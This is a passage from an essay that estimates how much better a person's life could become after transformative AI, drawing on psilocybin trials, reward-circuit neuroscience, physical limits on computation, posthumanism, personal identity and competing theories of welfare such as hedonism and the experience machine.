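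These results strongly support step 2, because a change in brain chemistry, on an afternoon chosen in advance, produced experiences that people ranked among the most important of their lives. But we can't calculate a ratio from these rankings, because someone's fifth most meaningful experience might be twice as good as an ordinary hour or two hundred times as good. The monitors also rated visible joy on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average peak rating rose from 0.6 with the placebo to 2.1 with the highest dose, but a scale that stops at 4 has the same problem as one that stops at 10.

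The volunteers were unusual too. All 18 took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally, and nearly all were college graduates. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* points out that in an earlier trial by Griffiths's group, the monitors told people beforehand that the session could increase their personal awareness and insight. The placebo only partly controlled for such expectations, because a high dose of psilocybin is hard to mistake for a sugar pill.

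The setting alone can't explain the ratings. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* compared psilocybin with a placebo at a mindfulness retreat. In the psilocybin group, 85 per cent placed the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives, while most of the placebo group compared theirs to something that happens every month, every year or every five years. Psilocybin produces such experiences less reliably without that preparation and support. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* surveyed about 1,180 people two to four weeks after they took the drug outside a trial. About 30 per cent ranked the experience among their ten most meaningful, and 15 per cent ranked it among their ten most psychologically challenging.

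Some people have such experiences without taking anything. In ecstatic epilepsy, a seizure causes feelings of intense joy or harmony. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy and wrote that one could give up ten years of life, or perhaps all of it, for a few seconds of the bliss he felt. They also quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love.

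Ten years of 16-hour days contain about 210 million waking seconds. If we take Dostoevsky's claim literally and "a few seconds" means five, each of them would be worth about 42 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating, and doubt that either would have chosen to die ten years earlier for another such experience. Neither man faced that choice, and their statements are good evidence that the experiences were extraordinary, but not that they were worth even a hundred times as much as ordinary life.

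Meditation is relevant because a person who can reach a blissful state by practice may be able to return to it. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* mentions jhana, a set of deeply absorbed and often very pleasant states in Buddhist meditation, and cites a 2013 case study by Hagerty and colleagues. They used brain scans and electrical recordings to study ecstatic meditation, and concluded that it can stimulate the brain's reward system from within. A case study can show that this is possible for someone, but not how many people could learn it, how long they could keep it up, or how many ordinary hours they would give up for one hour of it.

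### The third line of the calculation

Since the evidence doesn't settle what a peak hour is worth, it makes sense to try several values. Suppose that the illustrative person has lost her unpleasant hours and spends a tenth of her waking time, about an hour and a half a day, at a level worth *R* ordinary good hours per hour. The rest of her day is ordinarily good, and her total is

14.4 × 1 + 1.6 × *R*

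The table also shows her total if all 16 of her waking hours were at that level. The figures in brackets compare each total with her present +10.

| Value of a peak hour | A tenth of waking time | All waking time |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +19.2 (1.9 times) | +48 (4.8 times) |
| +10 | +30.4 (3.0 times) | +160 (16 times) |
| +100 | +174.4 (17.4 times) | +1,600 (160 times) |

A value of 3 means that she would give up three pleasant but unremarkable hours for one of her best hours, which is easy to believe. At 10, she would give up most of a waking day for one hour, which seems plausible for a few exceptional hours. At 100, she would give up more than six days of pleasant waking time, and the main support for a value that high is testimony like Russell's and Dostoevsky's.

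The choice of *R* largely determines the results. Peak hours provide a quarter of the total in the first row, just over half in the second and 92 per cent in the third. If *R* is 100, removing all of her suffering and drudgery accounts for only 6 of the 174.4 units. If *R* is 3, her total of +19.2 is lower than the +24 she got from being in a better mood all day. If she had both the peak hours and the better mood, her other hours would be worth +1.5 each and her total would be +26.4.

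Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help much. Someone who gives *R* a 45 per cent chance of being 3, 45 per cent of being 10 and 10 per cent of being 100 gets an average of about +39.8 for the left-hand column. The value of 100 accounts for 44 per cent of that average. If she raised its chance to 20 per cent and lowered the others to 40 per cent each, the average would rise to about +54.7, though she had learned nothing about how good anyone's best hours are. An estimate in the hundreds therefore mostly reflects a guess about *R*.

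The calculation leaves out any effect of peak hours on the rest of her life. Fourteen months after their last session, the Johns Hopkins volunteers still reported improvements in mood and behaviour, and their friends, relatives and colleagues had noticed changes too. But the trial had no untreated group for comparison over those months. *Connectedness as a candidate pathway linking psilocybin retreat experiences to sustained wellbeing* notes that the link between mystical experiences and later benefits seems substantially weaker outside clinical trials. A peak can also make later hours worse if it leaves someone restless or ashamed, so it is safer not to add a bonus for lasting benefits.

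### Whether people judge their best moments correctly

Most of what we know about peaks comes from memory, which could distort *R* in either direction. People tend to forget bad feelings faster than good ones, so a woman looking back on her wedding may remember the joy and forget how anxious she was about the speeches. Bostrom expects the opposite error, because he thinks people forget how good life is at its best. Seven hours after taking the highest dose in the Johns Hopkins trial, volunteers' scores for mystical experience averaged 76 per cent of the maximum. When they rated the same experience again at the 14-month follow-up, the average was 80 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that the experience had grown or shrunk in memory. But even the first score relied on memory, because the volunteers gave it after the main effects had worn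 off.

Asking people at random moments would avoid relying on memory, but it might take years to catch a single peak experience, and stopping to fill in a questionnaire could spoil it. Memory errors therefore make any precise ratio between people's best and ordinary hours unreliable, but they are hardly large enough to explain the whole difference.

People may also mistake intensity for value. Scientific American's *Emotionally Extreme Experiences, Not Just “Positive” or “Negative” Experiences, Are More Meaningful* reports that people find emotionally extreme experiences meaningful whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. This fits the psilocybin sessions, in which 7 of the 18 volunteers at some point felt extreme fear, feared they were going insane or felt trapped, and 8 had delusions or paranoid thoughts, such as believing that a child or loved one had died. These reactions made no consistent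 difference to how meaningful the volunteers later found the session.

One volunteer called her first session, at the highest dose, the worst experience of her life, and said she would rather spend three lifetimes meditating on a mountaintop than repeat it. Within a month she had decided it had slightly improved her life. She returned for a second session at a lower dose, and later rated it the most meaningful experience she had ever had. Her first session may have been worth having for what she learned, but it would be absurd to score those terrifying hours at +10.

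The illustrative person's scale already allows for this, because it depends on what she would give up to have an hour, not on how strong her feelings are. A terrifying hour scores below zero however meaningful it later seems. Applying the rule strictly makes peaks rarer than the surveys suggest, since many of the experiences that people call the most meaningful of their lives would no longer count. The rule also doesn't settle whether bliss unconnected to the real world is good for a person at all, because that depends on the theory of welfare.

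### Whether such hours could be common

Some peak experiences can't be frequent. People can have a first child only once, and a hard-won promotion would mean little if promotions came every day. The psychologist Abraham Maslow, who popularised the term "peak experience", pointed out that people often have one after overcoming a severe challenge or setback. According to Scientific American, a 2018 book by Bastian goes further, arguing that suffering is necessary for happiness. If he is right, removing suffering would also remove people's best experiences.

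This is probably true of some pleasures, such as relief, but it doesn't seem true of all. People who know a lot about music or wine often enjoy it more with practice. Jo Cameron, who feels almost no pain, is another counterexample, although her usual mood is presumably much milder than ecstasy. Novelty doesn't seem essential either. Half of the Johns Hopkins volunteers worked up to the highest dose over several sessions, and they reported larger lasting benefits from the high doses than those who started with the highest dose. But their sessions were a month apart, and a tenth of waking time is 584 hours a year, far more than anyone in the trial spent in such a state.

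Peaks can also make people less able to do anything else. On the highest dose, the volunteers' distance from ordinary reality reached an average of 3.2 out of 4 in the monitors' ratings, and some stopped responding to questions. Someone in that condition couldn't perform surgery or look after a toddler. This is manageable for a tenth of the day, since people already set aside much more time for sleep, but a whole life would need peaks that are compatible with thinking and acting. Some of Bostrom's examples are, such as talking brilliantly on a terrace or solving a hard problem. He also warns that every emotion has a function and that careless attempts to remove suffering could do damage, and Cameron's unnoticed burns are a small example of the risk.

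Extreme pleasure may also be hard for the brain to sustain. Bostrom's narrator admits that present-day humans "are not built for lasting bliss" and that it is a relief when things go back to normal. Neurons need a brief pause after each burst of activity, and repeated stimulation can make the brain less sensitive. Intense feelings may also use a lot of energy, in which case evolution would have favored keeping them short. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a limit on how fast neurons fire doesn't show how much pleasure is possible within that limit, and that getting used to something over time doesn't rule out extreme pleasure in the moment. Both replies are reasonable, but they support only the existence of very good hours and don't show that a person could feel that good all day.

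The calculation can also include recovery time. If a peak hour replaces an ordinarily good one, the person in the example gains *R* − 1 units. She loses 1 unit for each hour she then spends exhausted, in a neutral state, instead of having an ordinarily good hour. A peak hour worth 3 units therefore brings no net gain if she needs two hours to recover. One worth 10 breaks even at nine hours, and one worth 100 at ninety-nine. At the more believable values of *R*, frequent peaks benefit her only if she recovers quickly.

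No one is known to have spent close to all their waking hours at the level of their best ones, so reaching the values in the right-hand column of the table would probably require a different kind of brain. Those in the left-hand column would require much less. Someone who finds an hour and a half a day of music, love or meditation as good as four or five ordinary hours might reach the +19.2 without any change to their brain.

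## Looking for the limits: longer lives, altered minds and physical constraints

If an hour at her best is worth ten ordinary ones, the illustrative person would reach +160 a day by spending all her waking time at that level. Nobody has lived like that, and it may be impossible. It may also be impossible for any hour to be better than the best so far. Medicine might one day remove limits that come from how present brains work, but nothing could remove those that come from physics. Past some point, the improved life might also no longer be hers, or she might no longer care about further improvement.

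### How the brain limits pleasure

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats will work to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes rats that choose this stimulation over food and water. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, others run uphill over hurdles or endure electric shocks to reach the lever that delivers the current, and may press it for 24 hours or more until they collapse. The same article recounts an unpublished story about a monkey that held its switch so tightly that the experimenter couldn't prise it loose. A mechanic at the air force base solved the problem with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear.

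These animals' behaviour shows that they wanted the current, but it doesn't establish that they felt intense pleasure, or that a brain can sustain such pleasure for a whole day. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Wanting depends on large, robust brain circuits that use dopamine, while the circuits for liking are small and fragile. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, doesn't make people rate their pleasures higher.

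Wanting and liking can separate in people too. Berridge cites an experiment in which cocaine users worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too low for them to feel any pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that blocking dopamine reduced how much people wanted food, cocaine or heroin, but not how much they said they liked it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that addiction develops when drugs make a vulnerable person's dopamine system oversensitive, which increases wanting but not liking. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, the urges can last for years after someone stops taking the drug, even if the pleasure had faded long before.

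This is a problem for the illustrative person's scale, which measures the value of an hour by what she would give up to have it. Someone addicted to heroin might give up ten ordinary hours for one hour that she barely enjoys. The scale therefore has to be based on what the illustrative person would choose when she is calm and knows what the hour is like, because a craving would make it look much better than it is.

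Experiments on people are a more direct test of whether electricity can cause pleasure, but most are old and of poor quality. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 report in which the psychiatrist Robert Heath's group at Tulane University implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to stimulate himself. Patients with schizophrenia told Heath that they felt pleasure when he stimulated an area called the medial septum. But according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, the treatment did little for their illness, and the group's early operations often led to complications such as infections and seizures. These reports suggest that electricity can produce pleasure directly, but they don't show how much or whether it would last.

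Tolerance is the main reason to doubt that it would last. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* gives the standard psychiatric definition of tolerance as needing much more of a substance for the same effect, or getting much less effect from the same amount. Suppose a treatment raises the illustrative person's hours from +1 to +5, but the extra 4 units shrink by a tenth each week. After half a year, her hours would be worth only about +1.26.

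Brains don't respond to everything this way. Jo Cameron, for example, seems to have been cheerful all her life. Rats also cope better with long stimulation than the early experiments suggested. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports stimulating a reward pathway in rats without a break for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but stabilised within three weeks and then gained it back. However, they couldn't control the current, and their weight doesn't show whether they enjoyed the stimulation.

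*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) regards boredom and tolerance as products of evolution. Pleasure evolved to make animals do things that helped them reproduce, and an animal that stayed delighted with its last meal would have little reason to look for the next one. Designers of a new kind of mind could loosen these restrictions. This account is plausible for boredom but less convincing for tolerance, some of which may protect brain cells from damage. If so, removing it would require different cells as well as different instincts.

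Our present brains may also have a limit on how happy they can be while still working properly. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, suspects that beyond some level of lasting happiness, people would succumb to mania or some other imbalance that kept them from engaging with the world. He thinks minds built differently might avoid this, because different degrees of pleasure could guide them as pleasure and pain guide us. Touching a hot pan might lower such a person's hour from +8 to +3, giving them a reason to let go. Nobody has built a mind like that, so we don't know whether such a drop would make the person let go quickly enough.

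### What physics allows

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the human brain is a specific and limited organ. It has about 100 billion neurons, uses about 20 watts of power, and sends signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second. Physics allows far more. Light, for example, travels about a million times as fast as a signal at 300 metres a second.

The brain is also far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With 20 watts, the number of bits that a perfect computer could erase each second is therefore

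20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections passes on one signal a second, the total is about 10¹⁴ signals a second. The comparison is crude because a signal isn't the same as an erased bit, but this total would have to be too low by a factor of 70 million to close the gap.

Carlsmith also argues that the differences in brain size and structure between ants and mice, mice and monkeys, and monkeys and us are fairly small compared with what is possible. He thinks a cautious and sustained effort to explore the other possibilities would probably reveal experiences far better than any so far.

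But these figures are about computation, and nobody knows how welfare depends on it. Suppose that the best hour a present brain can have is worth +10, and that an improved brain does a million times as much computation. The new best hour is worth +10 million if welfare rises in proportion to computation, +16 if each tenfold increase in computation adds one unit, and still +10 if pleasure depends on a small circuit that is already at its maximum. The physical limits on computation do not rule out any of these values.

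A bigger brain doesn't always mean greater welfare. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but few of us would infer that their lives can be three times as good. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as people with perfect sight. A brain could therefore become far more powerful without improving its owner's welfare.

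Running a mind faster would give a person more hours of experience, but it wouldn't make each hour better either. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times as fast as we do. A person who ran a thousand times as fast would fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year.

The best argument that pleasure could be more intense is that evolution had more reason to produce extreme pain than extreme pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom infer that engineers could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst torments. If someone's worst possible hour is −100 and her best is +10, making her pleasure as intense as her pain would raise her best hour to +100. This is a good reason to think evolution didn't make pleasure as intense as it could have. But pleasure and pain don't work in exactly the same way, so whatever makes pain so intense may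 not work for pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss what a maximum might look like. They suggest that even a feeling that took up all of a mind's attention and overrode every other concern might be exceeded, because a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain more of that feeling. That may be so, but without a theory of consciousness we can't tell whether someone with a larger mind would be any better off.

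### Greater health, understanding and emotion

Pleasure is only one thing that could improve. Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. The three capacities he considers are staying healthy and active, thinking and appreciating things, and enjoying life and responding well to other people. An altered human could be posthuman in this sense, so the upper bound has to cover posthuman lives.

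He asks readers to imagine how the change might begin. A minor knee problem goes away, difficult ideas start to make sense, and you notice structure in music that you used to miss. You play the saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching television. By your 170th birthday, you have invented new art forms and listen to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. The early improvements are easy to believe because they are within the range of people alive today, but the later ones need supporting arguments.

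Bostrom's main argument is that people who know most about the high end of a capacity usually want more of it. He cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, who said how much of their remaining time they would trade for excellent health. About 41 per cent would not give up any, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Younger people's answers are less consistent. In one survey, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said living that long would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise, and avoid alcohol and stress.

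Bostrom makes a similar case for thinking and appreciation. Talented musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, so it would be odd if the benefit of greater ability stopped exactly at the top of the present human range. The evidence is thin, since he relies on anecdotes and his own observations. He also admits that some people may have become talented because they were already unusually keen.

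Even if every improvement brings some benefit, the total may have a limit. Suppose one improvement is worth 1 unit, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on. Together they never add up to more than 2. Bostrom accepts that it would be harder to determine whether the benefits of greater capacities shrink, grow or stay the same.

He finds it hardest to say what a greater emotional capacity would be. A child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and he suggests we may be in the same position with emotions no human has had. He doesn't take a firm stand on whether such emotions are possible.

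His other argument is that posthumans could live in so many more ways than we can that we would be lucky to have the best ones already. He compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. When someone climbs the ridge and sees lakes, forests and the sea, they can reasonably expect to find valuable things there. This argument seems right, although he accepts that some of the new possibilities would be horrible. But it doesn't show how much better the best ones are. The tallest person in a city of a million is probably taller than the tallest in a village of a hundred, but not ten thousand times as tall, even though the city has ten thousand times as many people.

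### Whether she would still be the same person

A much better life is good for the illustrative person only if she is the one living it. Bostrom gives the example of Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. If a scientist gradually replaced Bloggs's memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, there would be another Haydn, but Bloggs would probably be gone.

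A person could gain posthuman abilities and still keep her memories and much of her character. Bostrom thinks she is most likely to remain the same person if she chooses each step freely and the changes are gradual, add to her old abilities without replacing them, and make sense as part of her life story. Keeping many of her old desires and relationships would also help.

The philosopher Walter Glannon argues that even a 200-year life would be too long for one person, because her later self would share no memories or plans with her earlier self. Bostrom replies that people can have projects that take centuries, and that better memory could let them remember their earlier lives. He adds that adults don't remember being small children, and small children don't plan decades ahead, yet nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

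The comparison with childhood is Bostrom's strongest point, because growing up changes people more than most proposed enhancements would. But an adult has more to lose than a baby, since she may have a marriage, a sense of humour her friends rely on, and work she wants to finish. Bostrom accepts that a man who is deeply committed to his wife might be worse off becoming posthuman if she strongly objected. A long series of small changes could also leave someone with almost nothing in common with who they were at the start, even if every step seemed safe. The need to remain the same person therefore limits how much someone can gain, although nobody knows where that limit is.

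Another objection is that welfare depends on what kind of being you are. A healthy clover is already doing as well as a clover can, so it wouldn't benefit from becoming a rhododendron. Perhaps a human, likewise, can only flourish as a human. Bostrom replies that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, whereas people care about what happens to them and may want things that their present nature rules out. He also points out that needing sleep gives humans a reason to sleep, but no reason to remain beings who need it.

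This example makes a simple addition to the calculation. Suppose the illustrative person is in the better mood worth +1.5 an hour, and that she no longer needs to sleep. Her daily total rises from +24 to

24 × (+1.5) = +36

This is 3.6 times her present total. The estimate assumes that she wouldn't tire of being awake and that sleep has no value of its own, so people who enjoy dreaming would gain less.

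### Whether a very long life becomes tedious

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against living forever in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her aged 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams thinks this would eventually happen to anyone. His argument depends on what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Someone may want lunch only if she will be alive to eat it, but wanting to finish a novel or see her children grow up gives her a reason to be alive. If her character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy all such desires or lose interest in them, and her life will become tedious because everything that could happen to someone like her will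 have happened already. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, the life that continues may no longer be hers in a way that gives her any reason to want it now.

*Would immortality be desirable* (2012) explains how critics have challenged both halves of the argument. Donald Bruckner argues that people wouldn't run out of desires, because they forget things, regain old interests and invent new things to do. John Martin Fischer, in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994), distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times from those they can enjoy repeatedly, such as good food, music and sex. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may never want to climb it again, but people don't usually give up music because they have heard enough of it. Fischer also argues that a person's character can change a great deal while she remains the same person, as it does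 in ordinary lives.

These replies make it hard to believe that boredom is inevitable, although some people might well get bored. Aaron Smuts rejects Williams's argument but reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that someone with limited abilities can complete only a finite number of significant projects, so in an infinite life she would end up endlessly frustrated. Greater abilities would postpone this frustration, but would prevent it only if they kept growing.

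All these arguments are about endless life, but the longer lives that medicine might make possible would still end. In Bostrom's model, life expectancy after superintelligence is about 1,400 years. If a worthwhile project takes ten years, someone who lives that long needs 140 of them, which isn't obviously more than she could find. She could also choose to die, as Elina did. If she lived a hundred years at +24 a day and then 900 neutral years, her life would average +2.4 a day, but if she ended it when it became tedious, the average would stay at +24.

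In "Fun Theory", a series of essays from around 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether people would ever run out of worthwhile things to do. People could easily prevent boredom by removing their capacity for it, but Yudkowsky thinks that capacity is worth keeping. Without it, they might repeat the same perfect moment forever and count that as a good life. He is horrified by a character in a Greg Egan novel who alters his own mind to become passionate about carving table legs, and who has carved more than 160,000 of them.

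Yudkowsky thinks an experience is new in the way that matters only if it teaches a person something. The 160,000th table leg has a slightly different grain from the one before, but the carver learns nothing from it. People would need to keep finding new kinds of challenge. He thinks they could if their minds kept growing, since a larger mind can understand games, ideas and art that a smaller one can't.

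A mind of fixed size can be in only a finite number of states, so if it lived forever it would eventually have to repeat itself. The number of states is not a practical constraint, because even 300 on-off switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But most of a brain's possible states would have no value, and many of the others would differ only trivially from one another. Yudkowsky makes a good case that people would have enough to do for a very long time, but he doesn't show that their lives would keep getting better, because new activities might be no better than earlier ones.

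### What digital minds imply for humans

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans can. They list nine ways this could happen, including faster thinking, lower living costs, more intense pleasure and very easily satisfied desires. If any of these minds had much better lives than ours, that would raise the question of whether we could have such lives too.

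Several of the nine ways have no bearing on how good one life can be. For example, digital minds could copy themselves quickly and need little energy, so a fixed amount of resources could support many more of them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse the welfare of one being with the combined welfare of a large population. Shulman and Bostrom do mention that the philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as those of the best-off humans, though it is easy to imagine a population of millions.

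Their points about more intense and longer-lasting pleasure are only indirectly relevant to humans. They assume that a suitably designed computer could be conscious, which not everyone accepts. They also expect that altering a human brain would be harder and more expensive than designing a mind from scratch, and that radical changes could destroy the person's identity. A digital mind in lasting bliss would show that such bliss is possible for some mind. To apply that result to the illustrative person, one would have to show that she could become that kind of mind, perhaps by having her brain copied into a computer, and still be herself.

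### Whether human values extend that far

Carlsmith's best guess is that if he is wrong about how good life could become, it is because of human values, not physics. Humans may be unable to value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. People could then have no reason to give up much for extraordinary new kinds of experience, even if the future contained them.

Comparing lives through gambles makes this idea precise. Suppose that, after careful thought, the illustrative person would never swap her present life for a gamble with less than a 2 per cent chance of a better life and a neutral life otherwise, however good the better life would be. On this measure, no life could be more than 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times as good for her as her present one, even if physics allowed experiences a million times as intense.

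It would be hard to find out whether her values have such a limit, since her refusal may reflect only caution or a lack of imagination. Her values might also change once she had the new experiences, as a child's do when she grows up and falls in love. If what counts is what she would want after having them, her present refusal doesn't prove much. But her later approval would also be weak evidence if engineers can rewrite what she wants, because they could make her value almost anything, including table legs.

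Nobody has derived a firm upper bound from any of these considerations. For one day of her life, it would have the form

24 × *V*

where *V* is the highest value that an hour could have for her. To calculate *V*, we would need to know how the activity of a brain determines how good an hour is for its owner, and how high that value could go in any brain that physics allows. We would then have to exclude every brain that she couldn't have while remaining herself, and decide whether her present or her later values should settle what the hour is worth. Neuroscience can't yet do even the beginning of this for the hour she is having now. The best hour that she or anyone like her has had gives a minimum for *V*, but no one has established a maximum.

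## Testing the estimate against different theories of a good life

Curing the illustrative person's back pain makes her life better on every theory of welfare. The value of a +160 day is more controversial, because she could reach that score by feeling wonderful and doing nothing. The gap between the lower and upper bounds therefore depends on which theory of welfare is correct.

Imagine three lives that she might lead after transformative AI:

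- A life of bliss. She lies in a warm room, where every waking hour feels as good as ten ordinary ones. She does nothing, learns nothing and sees nobody.
- An active life. She restores old buildings, studies physics, brings up two children and has close friends. Her moods are about what they are in an ordinarily good hour today.
- A life of engineered contentment. Engineers have changed her desires so that she wants only a clean room and a bowl of soup each evening. She always gets both, and feels almost nothing.

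If only feelings count, her days are worth +160 in the life of bliss, about +16 in the active life and about 0 in the life of engineered contentment.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonists would choose the life of bliss. On their view, the upper bound is a life in which every hour is the best a person could experience, so it depends entirely on *V*, the unknown maximum value of an hour. If *V* is 10 and she no longer needs sleep, her best possible day is worth 24 × 10 = +240, compared with a lower bound of +13 to +16.

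Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would feel as if you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. If only feelings matter, you should plug in for life, since the machine can provide better feelings than the world does. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers have treated that refusal as a refutation of hedonism.

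Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred reality when asked Nozick's question. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven 2018), 71 per cent of people refused when asked a shorter version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

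But people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may worry that the machine will break down, feel responsible for their families, or find the tank horrifying. They may also prefer to keep the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

To test for this bias, Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent would stay if the alternative was life in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent if it was life as a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people's usual refusal to enter Nozick's machine isn't evidence that they value contact with reality. However, the machine is the status quo in his version, so the same bias would make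 people want to stay in it. Only 24 people answered the prison question.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He asked respondents to advise a stranger who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of the stranger's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. About 55 per cent said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life, compared with 16 per cent who said they would plug into Nozick's machine themselves.

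Status quo bias explains only part of this difference. In an earlier round of the experiment, about 48 per cent of respondents recommended the machine when it would be a change for the stranger, and just over 60 per cent when he had already spent half his life in one. The rest of the difference probably comes from choosing for somebody else and from removing distractions, such as the fear that the machine would fail.

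Rowland noticed that Weijers had made the machine far more enjoyable than real life, so someone could recommend it while still thinking that reality matters, just as a person might accept a dull job for enough money without thinking that dullness is good. Rowland asked 81 people about a version of the case in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality for him. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

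These results suggest that most people value contact with reality for its own sake, but they don't show how much. Even a tiny preference for reality would settle a choice between equally pleasant lives. The illustrative person would prefer the active life to the life of bliss only if she valued reality, activity and relationships at more than 160 − 16 = 144 units a day beyond the feelings they give her. Nozick's argument therefore casts doubt on hedonism but doesn't rule out a ceiling that depends mostly on pleasure.

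### When desires are easy to change

The upper bound may be surprisingly easy to reach on desire-satisfaction theories, which *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI* (Tasioulas, 2024) describes as popular with economists. Suppose the illustrative person has 20 desires and the world satisfies 12 of them. If her welfare is the share of her desires that the world satisfies, she is at 60 per cent. She can reach 100 per cent by getting the other eight things she wants, or by no longer wanting them.

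Counting the total number of satisfied desires removes the ceiling but doesn't solve the problem. Engineers could give someone a million new desires that are already satisfied, such as the desire that seven be a prime number. Giving more weight to strong desires wouldn't help either, because the engineers could make the new desires strong too.

If any desire counts, the life of engineered contentment is perfect, although almost nobody would want it for their child. In a more ordinary case, a girl whose family keeps her out of school may grow up with no wish for an education. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argue that such deprivation is bad for people even when their desires have adapted to it (cited in Kauppinen 2023, *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*). Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that future people might engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they are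 happy with "tragically mediocre circumstances". Surveys of satisfaction wouldn't reveal the loss, because nobody in that world would complain.

Defenders of desire theories usually respond by restricting which desires count. Some count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. That would exclude a wish to drink from a glass she doesn't know is poisoned, but it might not exclude the wish for soup. She could know everything about friendship and physics and still prefer soup, because the engineers changed her desires, not her beliefs.

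Another restriction counts only desires that arise without manipulation. This works if the engineers altered her against her will, but less well if she asked them to. It also requires a way to distinguish manipulation from upbringing, since parents shape what their children want too.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested giving priority to people's preferences about their lives as a whole. He imagined a drug that causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning. The drug gives no pleasure, and the supply is free and will never run out. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day, but most people would prefer a life without the addiction, and Parfit's suggestion gives that preference priority. The engineers could get around this rule by making her want a whole life of soup. To exclude that, we would have to ask what she wanted for herself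 before they changed her.

If a person's present values determine how good her life is, she can't reach the upper bound just by adopting desires that are easier to satisfy. The upper bound is then the best life she could want now after careful thought, and nobody knows how good that life would be.

### Achievement, knowledge and friendship

On objective-list theories, the active life is probably the best of the three, because it contains achievement, knowledge and friendship as well as some pleasure. According to perfectionists, such things belong on the list because people do well by developing and using their characteristic capacities, such as reason. Kauppinen thinks the result matters as well as the activity. If two engineers work equally well on a new superconductor, but impure materials ruin one's attempt, the successful engineer has gained something the other hasn't.

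Perfectionists find it harder to explain why pain is bad. A headache and a blissful massage can both stop someone from thinking about the stars, yet the headache is clearly worse for her. Kauppinen answers that an unpleasant experience itself creates the aim of ending it, so a person in pain is failing at something for as long as it lasts. If he is right, a perfectionist can give the illustrative person's sore back roughly the same weight as a hedonist would. If he is wrong, curing it would count only for what it enables her to do, and the minimum gain would be smaller.

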